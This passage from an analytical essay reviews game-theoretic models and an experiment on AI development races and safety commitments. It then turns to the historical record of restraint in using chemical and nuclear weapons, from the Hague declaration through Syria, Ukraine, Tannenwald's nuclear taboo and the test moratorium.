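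Faster detection does not always help, however. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is irreversible and each firm suspects that its rival may never stop. If trust is low, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. If trust is moderate, learning sooner that a rival has stopped can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first, which removes the equilibrium in which both stop at once. Making detection even faster restores that equilibrium.

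### More teams and more information

The best-known early model of an AI race, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is a single-round game in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is also its probability of avoiding a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds another team's success, and at its maximum of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

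Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when enmity is 1 and skill varies between 0 and 2.

| What teams know about skill | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about their own | 0% | 60% |
| Their own level only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's level | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when there are more teams, and also when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by cutting safety, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk.

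But the other two results have exceptions. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill level, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took chances. When enmity and the importance of skill are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's skill level than only their own.

The finding about information and the case for verification need not conflict, because they concern different kinds of knowledge. In this model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, but they choose only once and so cannot respond to a broken promise. Verification lets a rival check whether a promise is being kept. The difficulty is that an inspection may also reveal how capable the inspected party is.

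### Commitments, sanctions and over-regulation

The Anh Han and his collaborators use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy those who do better and sometimes try a strategy at random, rather than calculating the best one. In their baseline model, from *To regulate or not* (2019), precautions reduce safe developers' payoff and slow them down. Unsafe developers move faster but may lose everything in a disaster, a risk that only they bear.

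When the race is short and unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development, the outcome in the model depends on the risk of disaster. If the risk is below about 33 percent, unsafe development spreads and gives the players a higher total payoff. If it is above about 78 percent, safe development spreads and is also better for the players. Between these levels, the players would do better if they all developed safely, but unsafe development still spreads.

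Punishing all unsafe development helps in the middle zone, but below 33 percent it can deter developers from taking risks that are worth taking, which Han and his collaborators call over-regulation. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only in the middle zone, but it may not know how risky a new technology is until people are using it.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes punishing only those who promise to be safe and then break the promise. Before each race, two players can agree to develop safely. If either refuses, there is no agreement, and most players who were willing to commit develop unsafely too. A player that commits and then cheats is slowed down as punishment, either by its partner, which also takes some loss, or by an outside institution.

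In their simulations, players who take risks and openly refuse to commit prevail when the danger is low. In the lower part of the middle zone, the most successful players commit, keep their word and punish cheats. When the danger is higher still, players develop safely without needing a commitment. However, if punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some players commit and then cheat.

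This is a fairly strong argument for voluntary commitments with penalties, but most AI companies' promises have none. Over-regulation also depends on the assumption that an unsafe developer harms only itself. If a disaster would hurt the public too, fewer risks are worth taking, and a developer's freedom to refuse a commitment looks much less attractive.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a version of this race on 338 people recruited online. Pairs chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, for a prize that went to whoever was ahead at the end. Unsafe choices were faster and paid more, but increased the chance that a winner would lose everything, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Contrary to the two preregistered hypotheses, people did not choose safety more often at 90 percent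 than at 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

An unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round did predict an unsafe choice. Among players who had just chosen safely and were level in the race, the odds of choosing unsafely were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The effect of falling behind is less certain, despite the paper's title, because it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. All these patterns came from exploratory analysis, so confirming them would require a new experiment.

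Fernández Domingos and Han also built a new evolutionary model that includes players who copy their opponent's last move. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, the most successful strategy is to be unsafe every time. At 60 percent, it is to start unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90 percent, it is to start safe and then copy. The model best fitted the experiment when successful strategies spread only weakly and behaviour was more random, so the fit provides modest support for the theory.

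### Which conclusions survive

All these models use payoffs that their builders chose and treat a company or a state as a single decision-maker. A real company contains investors who want growth, researchers who may resign over a broken promise, and a chief executive who may care less about the distant future than the company should. These divisions can strengthen or weaken restraint. An employee who reports a secret training run exposes a breach sooner, while a new president may abandon a predecessor's agreement. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) calls for models that include users, public scandals and institutions, which most of the present models leave out.

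The number of rivals has no consistent effect, and its effect can change direction even within the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the race used by Fernández Domingos and Han, in groups of up to five, and found no single effect of adding players. Some of the language models could recite the rules but lost track of the race, so their choices are weak evidence of what companies would do. The formal models more consistently support the claim that greater danger produces more restraint, but the people in the experiment did not respond to the difference between a 60 and a 90 percent risk.

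A larger advantage for the winner makes restraint harder in nearly every model that varies that advantage, whether the players are teams, firms or states. Slow detection of breaches usually makes restraint harder too, except where the danger alone is enough to deter a breach or where quick detection tempts each side to wait for the other. In most models where mutual restraint is stable, mutual racing is also stable, so rivals can share an interest in holding back and still race if each expects the other to race.

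## The historical record on chemical weapons

Governments banned gas shells in 1899, used gas on a huge scale from 1915, banned it again in 1925, and then fought the Second World War largely without it. Historians study the records those governments left to learn why particular ones held back, because models of rivalry can't show this.

### What records can establish

In process tracing, researchers start with rival explanations and work out what evidence each would leave behind. If a government considered using gas but decided against it because it feared retaliation, its staff papers should discuss the enemy's stocks and the exposure of its own cities, and its leaders should have seen those papers before deciding. If it thought gas was useless, the papers should contain low estimates of its effect. Evidence that the government was sure its enemy had no gas would rule out fear of a gas attack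 in return. An official's complaint about a moral constraint would strongly support the explanation that moral objections prevented its use.

Archives can establish who proposed what and when, and what they believed about the enemy. They are much less reliable on motives. An officer who finds gas repugnant may argue that it is impractical because he expects that argument to win. Memoirs and public statements tend to flatter their authors.

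Governments also keep embarrassing files closed. Price and Tannenwald listed France's war in Algeria among the cases in which a state did not use chemical weapons even though it did not fear retaliation in kind. The historian Christophe Lafaye has since documented that French troops used toxic gas there against fighters hiding in caves.

### A ban before the weapon

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments declared that they would not use shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Nobody had yet developed such a shell. The American delegate, Alfred Mahan, refused. He saw no logic in sparing men from gas while navies could sink a ship at night and drown its crew. According to Price and Tannenwald, most delegates accepted the ban because they did not expect it to matter much.

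Richard Price calls his method genealogy, a term he takes from Nietzsche and Foucault. A genealogist traces how people came to see a moral rule as natural, and looks for the accidents that its later supporters have forgotten. Price argues that the taboo on chemical weapons owes much to such accidents, and that neither the cruelty of gas nor its limited usefulness can explain it.

Germany broke the ban at Ypres in April 1915, when its troops released chlorine from cylinders. German officials argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with howitzers. They could also point out that the declaration mentioned only projectiles. Both sides used gas for the rest of the war, and it killed about 90,000 people by the usual estimate.

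Other weapons killed far more people than gas, and gas was the new weapon against which soldiers could best protect themselves, so the horror of those deaths doesn't easily explain the taboo. In Price and Tannenwald's account, much of the dread came later, from people who wanted to keep gas. The chemical industry and the armies' gas warfare departments, especially in the United States and Britain, wildly exaggerated the danger to win protective tariffs and avoid closure. Opponents of gas repeated the same frightening scenarios, so almost nobody was telling the public that the threat was smaller. The campaign instead led to new demands for a ban.

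At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon. The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed an absolute ban on its first use anyway, though he would have settled for less if other delegations had resisted strongly. The other delegations accepted the ban, partly because it seemed only to repeat the Hague declaration and a clause in the Treaty of Versailles. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

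This is good evidence that the ban was not inevitable. Price and Tannenwald go further and argue that governments would probably not have agreed to the later bans without the Hague declaration. Historians cannot settle this from documents. The cruelty of gas may also have mattered more than they allow, because the lobbyists could hardly have frightened people who did not already fear poison. The political scientist Michael Mandelbaum even attributed the aversion to human genes, which Price and Tannenwald find implausible. The campaign may have worked because dread of poison was widespread, but it ended in a treaty because of the accidents.

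### The Geneva Protocol and Ethiopia

The Geneva Protocol prohibits the use of poisonous gas and bacteriological weapons in war. It does not prohibit making or storing them, and it provides for no inspectors or penalties. Many governments, including those of Britain, France and the Soviet Union, joined with reservations under which they were bound only towards other members and were free to use gas against an enemy that used it first.

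These reservations were an escape clause, letting an actor drop its limit under stated conditions. They reduced the Protocol to a promise not to use gas first, much like the strategy of holding back until a rival defects. That made it easier for governments that distrusted each other to sign, but also gave each a reason to keep a stock of gas. The United States signed in 1925 but did not ratify until 1975. In the Senate debate, David Reed argued that it was more humane to blind an enemy for an hour than to stab him with a bayonet or riddle him with bullets.

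Italy had already ratified the Protocol when it invaded Ethiopia in 1935, and its aircraft sprayed and bombed Ethiopians with mustard gas. Italian officials argued that Ethiopia was unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation, rather than repeating Reed's argument that gas was humane. The League of Nations imposed limited sanctions on Italy over the invasion but lifted them in July 1936, after Italy had won. Italy did not officially admit using gas until 1996.

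Price and Tannenwald connect this with how the norm began. The Hague declaration applied only in wars among its signatories, and following such rules was one way for a state to show it belonged to "civilised" society. The norm therefore gave more protection to Europeans than to the people they colonised. In the 1930s, some observers took the use of gas in Ethiopia as a sign that the next European war would be a gas war, while others thought colonial wars were a separate matter.

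### Why the main powers did not use gas in the Second World War

Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States did not use gas as a battlefield weapon against one another in the Second World War. Germany murdered people with gas in extermination camps and Japan used it against Chinese troops, so clearly neither government objected to gas as such. Most histories combine several explanations for the restraint between the main powers.

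Wartime records directly support the view that fear of retaliation discouraged the use of gas. In July 1944, while German flying bombs were hitting London, Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would benefit Britain. Their planners replied that it would not be decisive and would lead Germany to use gas on British cities. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but according to post-war testimony, Hitler's advisers told him that the Allies probably had them too, and this mistake may have helped to deter him.

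However, both sides burned each other's cities even though retaliation was certain, so something must have made retaliation with gas seem worse. Fear of retaliation also poorly explains restraint in the Pacific. Price and Tannenwald argue that gas would have been enormously effective against soldiers in caves and tunnels, and that the United States had no retaliation to fear from Japan. The second claim is too strong, since Japan had gas and could have used more of it against America's Chinese allies. Until May 1945 the Americans also had to consider how Germany would respond. But fear of retaliation can't explain much about the last three months of the war.

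Military unreadiness explains restraint in using gas better at the start of the Second World War than at the end. In 1939 no army was equipped for a long gas campaign, partly because of the norm against gas, but by 1944 Britain and the United States had large stocks.

Many officers disliked gas because it depended on the wind, slowed an advance and forced their own men into masks. Jeffrey Legro, who compared restraint in three kinds of warfare, gives most weight to this sort of military culture. That culture is hard to separate from the norm against gas, because officers who had learned that gas was dishonourable may also have been quicker to find it impractical.

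There is less direct evidence for the norm. President Roosevelt declared in 1943 that civilised opinion had outlawed gas and that the United States would not use it first. A private exchange in Britain is more revealing than this public statement. In June 1940 General John Dill proposed using gas against German troops if they landed. One of his staff objected that some people would then wonder whether it mattered which side won. Britain still prepared to gas the beaches, so the moral objection was real but did not prevail when the country's survival seemed to be at stake.

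Churchill wanted to use gas in 1944 and had mocked the moral case against it. His planners' objections did not convince him, but he complained that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". Because he disagreed with both groups, his remark is good evidence of the norm and of the soldiers' reluctance.

The causes of restraint probably operated at different times. Between the wars, the norm kept gas out of ordinary military planning and meant that a government would have to choose to break a recognised rule to use it first. When leaders considered doing so, fear of retaliation and doubts about the military gain seem to have stopped them more often than conscience did.

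### Iraq and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran from 1983, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with gas at Halabja. By 1984, United Nations investigators had confirmed that these weapons had been used. But the Security Council's resolutions condemned the use of chemical weapons without naming Iraq, and the United States and other governments that feared an Iranian victory kept helping Iraq.

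Iraq's own conduct suggests that the norm against chemical weapons persisted during its war with Iran. Jurkovich argues that punishment by others is the main evidence of a norm, and by that test this one had nearly disappeared. But Iraq did not admit using gas until the last year of the war, and then said that it supported the general rule but had a right to defend its territory. Its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told critics that they were "living on a civilized continent". Price and Tannenwald note that Iraq, like Italy, asked for an exception and did not defend gas as an acceptable weapon.

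A much stronger treaty followed the weak response. In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris and reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol. Negotiators had been working on a fuller ban for years, and the end of the Cold War helped them finish it. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in 1997. It prohibits making and owning chemical weapons as well as using them, and allows no reservations to its articles.

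Full codification, with a ban on possession and a system of verification, came about seventy years after the first general ban on use. The 1899 and 1925 texts were a weaker form of codification. Governments accepted them before the taboo was strong, partly because they would give up little by doing so.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks compliance with the Convention in several ways:

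- Within 30 days of joining, a state must declare any chemical weapons it has and the factories that made them. It must also declare commercial plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts, since many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses.
- In routine inspections, OPCW staff compare these declarations with what they find on site. They watch the destruction of weapons and visit commercial plants to look for signs that someone has diverted chemicals.
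- In a challenge inspection, any member can demand that inspectors visit any site in another member state at short notice, whether or not that state has declared it. The state can't refuse, but it may shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

No member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. A government that requests one may be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, and may face a challenge itself. Members have much more often asked the OPCW to investigate alleged use or to help them collect evidence.

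The destruction of all declared stockpiles ended in July 2023. It had taken 26 years, according to *In the Post Destruction Era, a Continuous Need for the OPCW* by Arias (2024), then the head of the OPCW. Governments had given up a whole class of weapon and let outsiders watch. But inspectors could count only the weapons that governments had declared or that the inspectors had found themselves.

### Syria

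In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, noted that this attack moved foreign governments to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not. The United States threatened air strikes, and under a deal it made with Russia, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up its declared weapons.

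President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons after inspectors had verified the destruction of Syria's stockpile (Koblentz, *Chemical Security Is National Security*, 2026). His forces used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018, and the United States launched air strikes both times. L'Orient Today reports that Syria and its ally Russia repeatedly denied such attacks, despite the findings of UN and OPCW investigators. Russia had cooperated in 2013 but later protected Syria and tried to discredit the OPCW, according to CSIS's *Reviving Chemical Weapons Accountability in a Multipolar World*. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any state, according to Newsday.

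Soon after the Ghouta attack, Price (2013) argued that the attack was strengthening the taboo on chemical weapons. Both sides in Syria's civil war denied using gas, which suggested that nobody who wanted recognition as a legitimate government could admit to it. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, a history programme, he says that earlier violators also helped to confirm that using chemical weapons was aberrant by refusing to acknowledge that they had done so.

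This argument has some merit, but if obeying a norm and breaking it both count as strengthening it, no evidence could show that the norm had weakened. Better tests are whether the violator stops, whether others copy the violation and what penalties the violator faces. Assad did not stop, and eight years passed between Ghouta and the suspension. His denials are evidence that the rule survived, even though it did not protect the people he attacked.

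The larger change came after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and it revealed more than eleven years of inspections under his hostile government had. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the new government opened sites to inspectors, who found a hidden cache in 2026 that included rockets of the type used at Ghouta. Assad's government had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW suspects there were about 100 more. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he doubted the country's declaration would ever be completely accurate. *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) reports that the Executive Council restored those rights by consensus in July 2026.

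### Poisonings, tear gas and the position in late 2026

Some recent violations have targeted a single person. In 2017 two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Malaysia. In 2018 a Novichok nerve agent, a type developed in the Soviet Union, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, less than six months after the OPCW had verified the destruction of Russia's declared stocks. North Korea and Russia denied responsibility.

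More than twenty countries expelled Russian diplomats over the Skripal case, and in 2019 the Convention's members added Novichok agents to its list of the most tightly controlled chemicals. The addition strengthened the rules, but accusations against Russia continued. In February 2026 five European countries accused Russia of killing the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a chemical weapon, according to the Washington think tank FDD's page *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*.

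In Ukraine the dispute is mainly about CS, a tear gas that police may use against crowds but that the Convention forbids as a method of warfare. Laboratories working for the OPCW found CS in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench (OPCW, 2024) and, a few months later, in more grenades (OPCW, 2025). The OPCW did not say in either report who had used it (The Moscow Times, 2025), and Russia and Ukraine each accuse the other of using chemical weapons. The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, which Russia denies.

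On 17 November 2026, Ukraine published the first investigation to link CS, a tear gas, to the Russian military (Meduza, 2026, *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*). The investigation, which Ukraine carried out with the OPCW's help, covers a single incident in September 2024. By Ukraine's own count, there have been about 14,000 similar incidents. On 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop (Fenbert, 2026, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*). Russia's envoy replied that the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*).

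Russia's official denials fit the older pattern, but some people on its side have been much more open about chemical use. The University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents* mentions a Russian battalion commander who claimed in 2023 to have dropped chemical grenades on Ukrainian soldiers. The UK government (2024) cited a reporter for the state broadcaster Russia Today who presented footage of Russian forces dropping a gas grenade. The norm looks weakest for tear gas, which soldiers may regard as too mild to fall under the taboo and which gives an immediate advantage by driving troops out of trenches.

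Governments accused of using chemical weapons still don't claim a right to use them. At the November 2026 conference of the Convention's members, Sudan's delegation responded to allegations against its government by affirming its commitment to the treaty and saying that a national committee was looking into the allegations, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026). Other governments need inspectors to check such answers, but Koblentz reports that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

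## The historical record on nuclear weapons

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Few people expected this. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) recalls that in 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals, and that nobody seemed to find the claim extravagant.

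Fear of retaliation can explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other once both could strike back, but not why nuclear states held back against enemies that had no nuclear weapons. The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons. Tannenwald points to a second puzzle, that nuclear weapons often failed to deter states that had none. China attacked American troops in Korea in 1950, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Both may have expected their opponent not to use nuclear weapons.

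### Four American decisions

In 1945 the officials who knew about the atomic bomb assumed that they would use it as soon as it was ready, first against Germany and then, after Germany surrendered, against Japan. American aircraft had already killed 80,000 to 100,000 people in one raid on Tokyo that March, so using the new bomb seemed to continue the existing bombing campaign. A few scientists and officials objected to using it without warning, but they did not change the decision. President Truman's view shifted within days. On 10 August, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, he halted further atomic bombing and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

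By the Korean War, officials felt they needed a good reason to use the bomb. When China entered the war in November 1950 and threatened American forces with disaster, the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed using it mainly on military grounds. The country had few bombs to spare from the defence of Europe, Korea seemed to offer few good targets, and an indecisive strike would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. A State Department official raised a political objection, warning that even if an atomic attack did no more damage than a conventional one, the world would see the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". Diplomats also reported complaints that the United States would use such weapons on Asians but not on Europeans.

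Tannenwald suspects that attitudes to the bomb influenced even the military reasons for not using it in Korea. American troops had hardly trained to use nuclear weapons on a battlefield, partly because Truman had been reluctant to treat them as ordinary arms. Officers who favoured using the bomb tended to see good targets, and those who opposed it tended to see none. But they may have assessed the targets first and based their opinion of the bomb on that.

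President Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, wanted to judge nuclear weapons only by their cost and military effect. Seven times that spring, his National Security Council discussed using them. Both he and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, complained in these private meetings about a "taboo" that they wanted to destroy. Dulles conceded in March that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb".

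The council nevertheless approved a plan in May to attack China if peace talks failed. American troops would use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their trenches, then hit them with atomic weapons. China accepted terms a few weeks later. Tannenwald acknowledges that this timing partly explains why Eisenhower never used the bomb. She claims only that the taboo prevented a casual decision to use it and gave other events time to happen, and the minutes support that claim.

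In Vietnam, nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and railways. McGeorge Bundy, who advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on national security, recalled that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply mattered very little. Officials worried more that nuclear use would bring China into the war, though the Joint Chiefs thought this less likely than civilian leaders did. Robert McNamara and Dean Rusk, the Secretaries of Defense and State, later said they had thought nuclear use was morally wrong. They said so after non-use had become respectable, so documents from the time are better evidence. A White House list of options from September 1967 includes creating a nuclear "wasteland" in part of North Vietnam, an idea described there as "virtually unthinkable".

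President Nixon had fewer scruples about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his adviser Henry Kissinger drew up a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam, possibly including nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge protests against the war that October, and later wrote that using nuclear weapons would have caused an uproar that damaged his whole foreign policy. Kissinger denied that the government had ever considered using nuclear weapons in a concrete crisis, but Tannenwald thinks this denial is overstated.

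By the Gulf War of 1991, American leaders hardly discussed using nuclear weapons. When Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, asked about nuclear options, General Colin Powell replied, "Let's not even think about nukes." President George H. W. Bush privately decided not to use them even if Iraq attacked with chemical weapons, while his officials hinted to Iraq that he might. The United States could win without nuclear weapons, so it gave up little by not using them. But Tannenwald argues that it had built such strong conventional forces partly because of the stigma on nuclear weapons. Schelling was less confident in the norm. He thought that if Iraqi gas had devastated American troops and the president had felt he must escalate beyond conventional weapons, the president would have chosen nuclear ones.

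### How the taboo formed

*Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) traces the taboo on using nuclear weapons to public pressure, Cold War diplomacy, individual leaders' choices and repeated non-use. The first step was to treat nuclear weapons as a separate class of weapon. In 1945 people could see the atomic bomb either as a larger bomb or as something closer to poison gas. American officials played down reports of radiation sickness in Japan, partly because they feared the comparison with gas.

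Truman helped to set the bomb apart from other weapons by giving custody of it to a civilian agency instead of the armed forces. The United Nations also helped to set it apart by giving its opponents a permanent forum and a vocabulary. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, called for plans to eliminate atomic weapons, and in 1948 a UN commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons.

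Public pressure followed. In 1950 about 500 million people signed the Stockholm petition to ban the bomb. Communists led the campaign, which suited the Soviet Union because it had a larger army than its rivals and relied less on nuclear weapons. But many signatories had no interest in helping Soviet strategy. After the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1954, a broader movement of scientists, churches and peace groups spread the news that radioactive fallout was reaching animal bones and milk. Nuclear weapons came to seem more like poison, and by the mid-1950s most Americans told pollsters they opposed using them first.

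The Eisenhower administration fought back by trying to make small nuclear weapons seem ordinary. Under a policy document of October 1953, they were as available for use as other munitions, and Eisenhower said in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use them on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". By 1958 he accepted that about two-thirds of the world and half of American opinion opposed his policy.

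Each crisis that passed without nuclear use also made later use harder to justify. President Johnson said in 1964 that no nation had used the atom against another for "19 peril-filled years". Schelling reads this as describing an investment that one decision could destroy. Governments then wrote parts of the norm into agreements. Latin American states created a nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1967, and in 1978 the nuclear powers assured non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that they would not use nuclear weapons against them.

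In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the United States was a critical state because it had the most nuclear weapons and the most occasions to use them. Yet the norm against using them emerged despite US opposition, because US allies and many Americans wanted it. Luck mattered too. Tannenwald thinks that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all.

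### Rival explanations

The political scientist T. V. Paul doubts that the norm against using nuclear weapons is a taboo. In *Taboo or Tradition?* (Paul, 2010), he argues that a true taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states have war plans for using their weapons and have considered doing so in several crises. He prefers the term "tradition of non-use". In his account, the horrific effects of nuclear weapons would ruin the reputation of any state that used them, so leaders deter themselves. He thinks this tradition only partly explains non-use, and expects that governments could abandon it under enough pressure.

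Schelling stresses that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons is clear. This clarity makes it a focal point, an option that people settle on without negotiating because it stands out. Rivals can easily recognise a rule of "no nuclear weapons", but a rule of "only small ones" has no obvious size limit. Even a leader who sees nothing wrong with a very small nuclear bomb therefore has a reason not to use it.

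This explains some otherwise odd decisions. In the 1970s American experts unanimously dismissed a proposal to generate clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns, apparently because even useful nuclear explosions would make other nuclear explosions seem more normal. The Soviet Union publicly denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, but spent heavily on aircraft that would have been useful only in a non-nuclear war. Schelling takes this as evidence that both sides were observing a limit, even though the Soviet Union refused to acknowledge it.

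Tannenwald objects that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons did not stand out in 1945, and that campaigners and diplomats had to create it. Her account of where the line came from is compatible with Schelling's explanation of why rivals would keep to it.

A simpler explanation for restraint is that nuclear weapons were of little use on the battlefield. In 1967 four scientists who advised the Pentagon, including physicists Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg, studied their possible use in Vietnam. They concluded that scattered guerrillas were poor targets and that large American bases would be highly vulnerable if an enemy obtained nuclear weapons and retaliated.

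These explanations lead to different expectations about the records:

- If the weapons were useless, leaders should have lost interest because of low estimates of their effect, and nobody should have complained of a taboo.
- If leaders feared for their reputation, they should have talked about other people's reactions and been more willing to use the weapons in secret.
- If they were protecting a focal point, they should have worried about what would follow a first use, and treated the smallest weapon like the largest.
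- If they held a taboo, they should have refused to consider even a small, secret and effective strike.

Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist, came close to testing this when he briefed State Department planners in 1965. He described devices in which a nuclear explosion would propel metal projectiles or conventional explosives, so that the target would suffer only conventional damage. In one version, the nuclear explosion would take place in the United States. By his account, the planners rejected every version. Their response is hard to explain by the weapons' uselessness or by horror at their effects, but it is consistent with both a taboo and a focal point.

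The records from Korea help separate those two. Tannenwald found little sign that officials in the early 1950s worried about setting a precedent, and Schelling does not remember it as an important consideration either. The focal point therefore explains more about the 1960s and later than about Korea. Paul's emphasis on reputation fits Eisenhower and Nixon best. Tannenwald sees little reason to think that Nixon would have refrained if he could have used the weapons secretly. A taboo in the strict sense best describes the views of some of Kennedy's and Johnson's advisers, and the assumptions officials shared by 1991.

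Another use of nuclear weapons would provide better evidence. If non-use is only a convention, other states should feel freer to use them too, but if it is a taboo, they should condemn the user and tighten the rules. Schelling admitted he didn't know which would happen. Tannenwald thinks the norm could survive but calls it fragile, because a breach would be public and the community of states is small. Since she allows for either outcome, neither would clearly prove her wrong. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found only a weak aversion to nuclear use among Americans, so leaders may have overestimated public revulsion.

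Most of this evidence comes from the United States, whose archives are unusually open. Soviet leaders' restraint in Afghanistan suggests that the norm also influenced non-democracies, but it does not show what those leaders said in private.

### What the norm does not cover

The norm restrains states from using nuclear weapons first, but not from owning them. The American stockpile grew from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953, while the taboo was forming. *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo* (Battistelli and Farruggia, 2025) cites an estimate that states built about 125,000 warheads in the first seven decades of the nuclear age.

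The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 sets separate rules for possession. Most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, while the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep theirs for the time being but must pursue disarmament. Many non-nuclear members think the five have not met that obligation. The treaty's review conferences in 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document, although the immediate causes were disputes over the Middle East and Ukraine, respectively. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans possession outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

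Threats and modernisation also continue, because deterrence depends on persuading an enemy that the weapons might be used. A government can sincerely hope never to use its weapons and still spend heavily on making the threat to use them believable. Contrary to Paul's argument, war plans alone do not disprove the norm, but they keep nuclear use available to a leader who doesn't share it.

The norm against using nuclear weapons may have made other kinds of destruction easier to accept. In the Gulf War, the United States and its allies wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, which led to many civilian deaths from disease. They also used fuel-air explosives, and officials compared the blast to that of a small nuclear weapon. Tannenwald argues that the focus on nuclear weapons drew attention away from such methods.

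### The separate restraint on testing

Restraint on nuclear testing developed separately from restraint on use, because a test explosion attacks nobody. It began with protests over fallout. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in 1958, and Eisenhower remarked that August that world opinion was more powerful than thermonuclear weapons. The pause collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which prevented most of the fallout but let them continue testing underground.

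The present moratorium on nuclear testing grew from a series of national decisions. The Soviet Union announced a pause in 1991, and the US Congress imposed one in 1992. Britain, which had been testing in Nevada, had to stop too. France and China carried out their last announced tests in 1996, the year the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but it can take effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Most nuclear states stopped testing anyway. The United States gave up little by stopping, because it had already carried out more than a thousand tests and could use computer models to maintain its weapons. An international network of seismic and other stations operates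 even though the treaty is not in force, and it detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea is the only country known to have tested since.

Schelling argued that if nearly 200 states ratified the test ban, they would strengthen the convention against using nuclear weapons in war. He had never heard either side mention this benefit in the debate over the treaty.

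### Pressure on the norms since 2022

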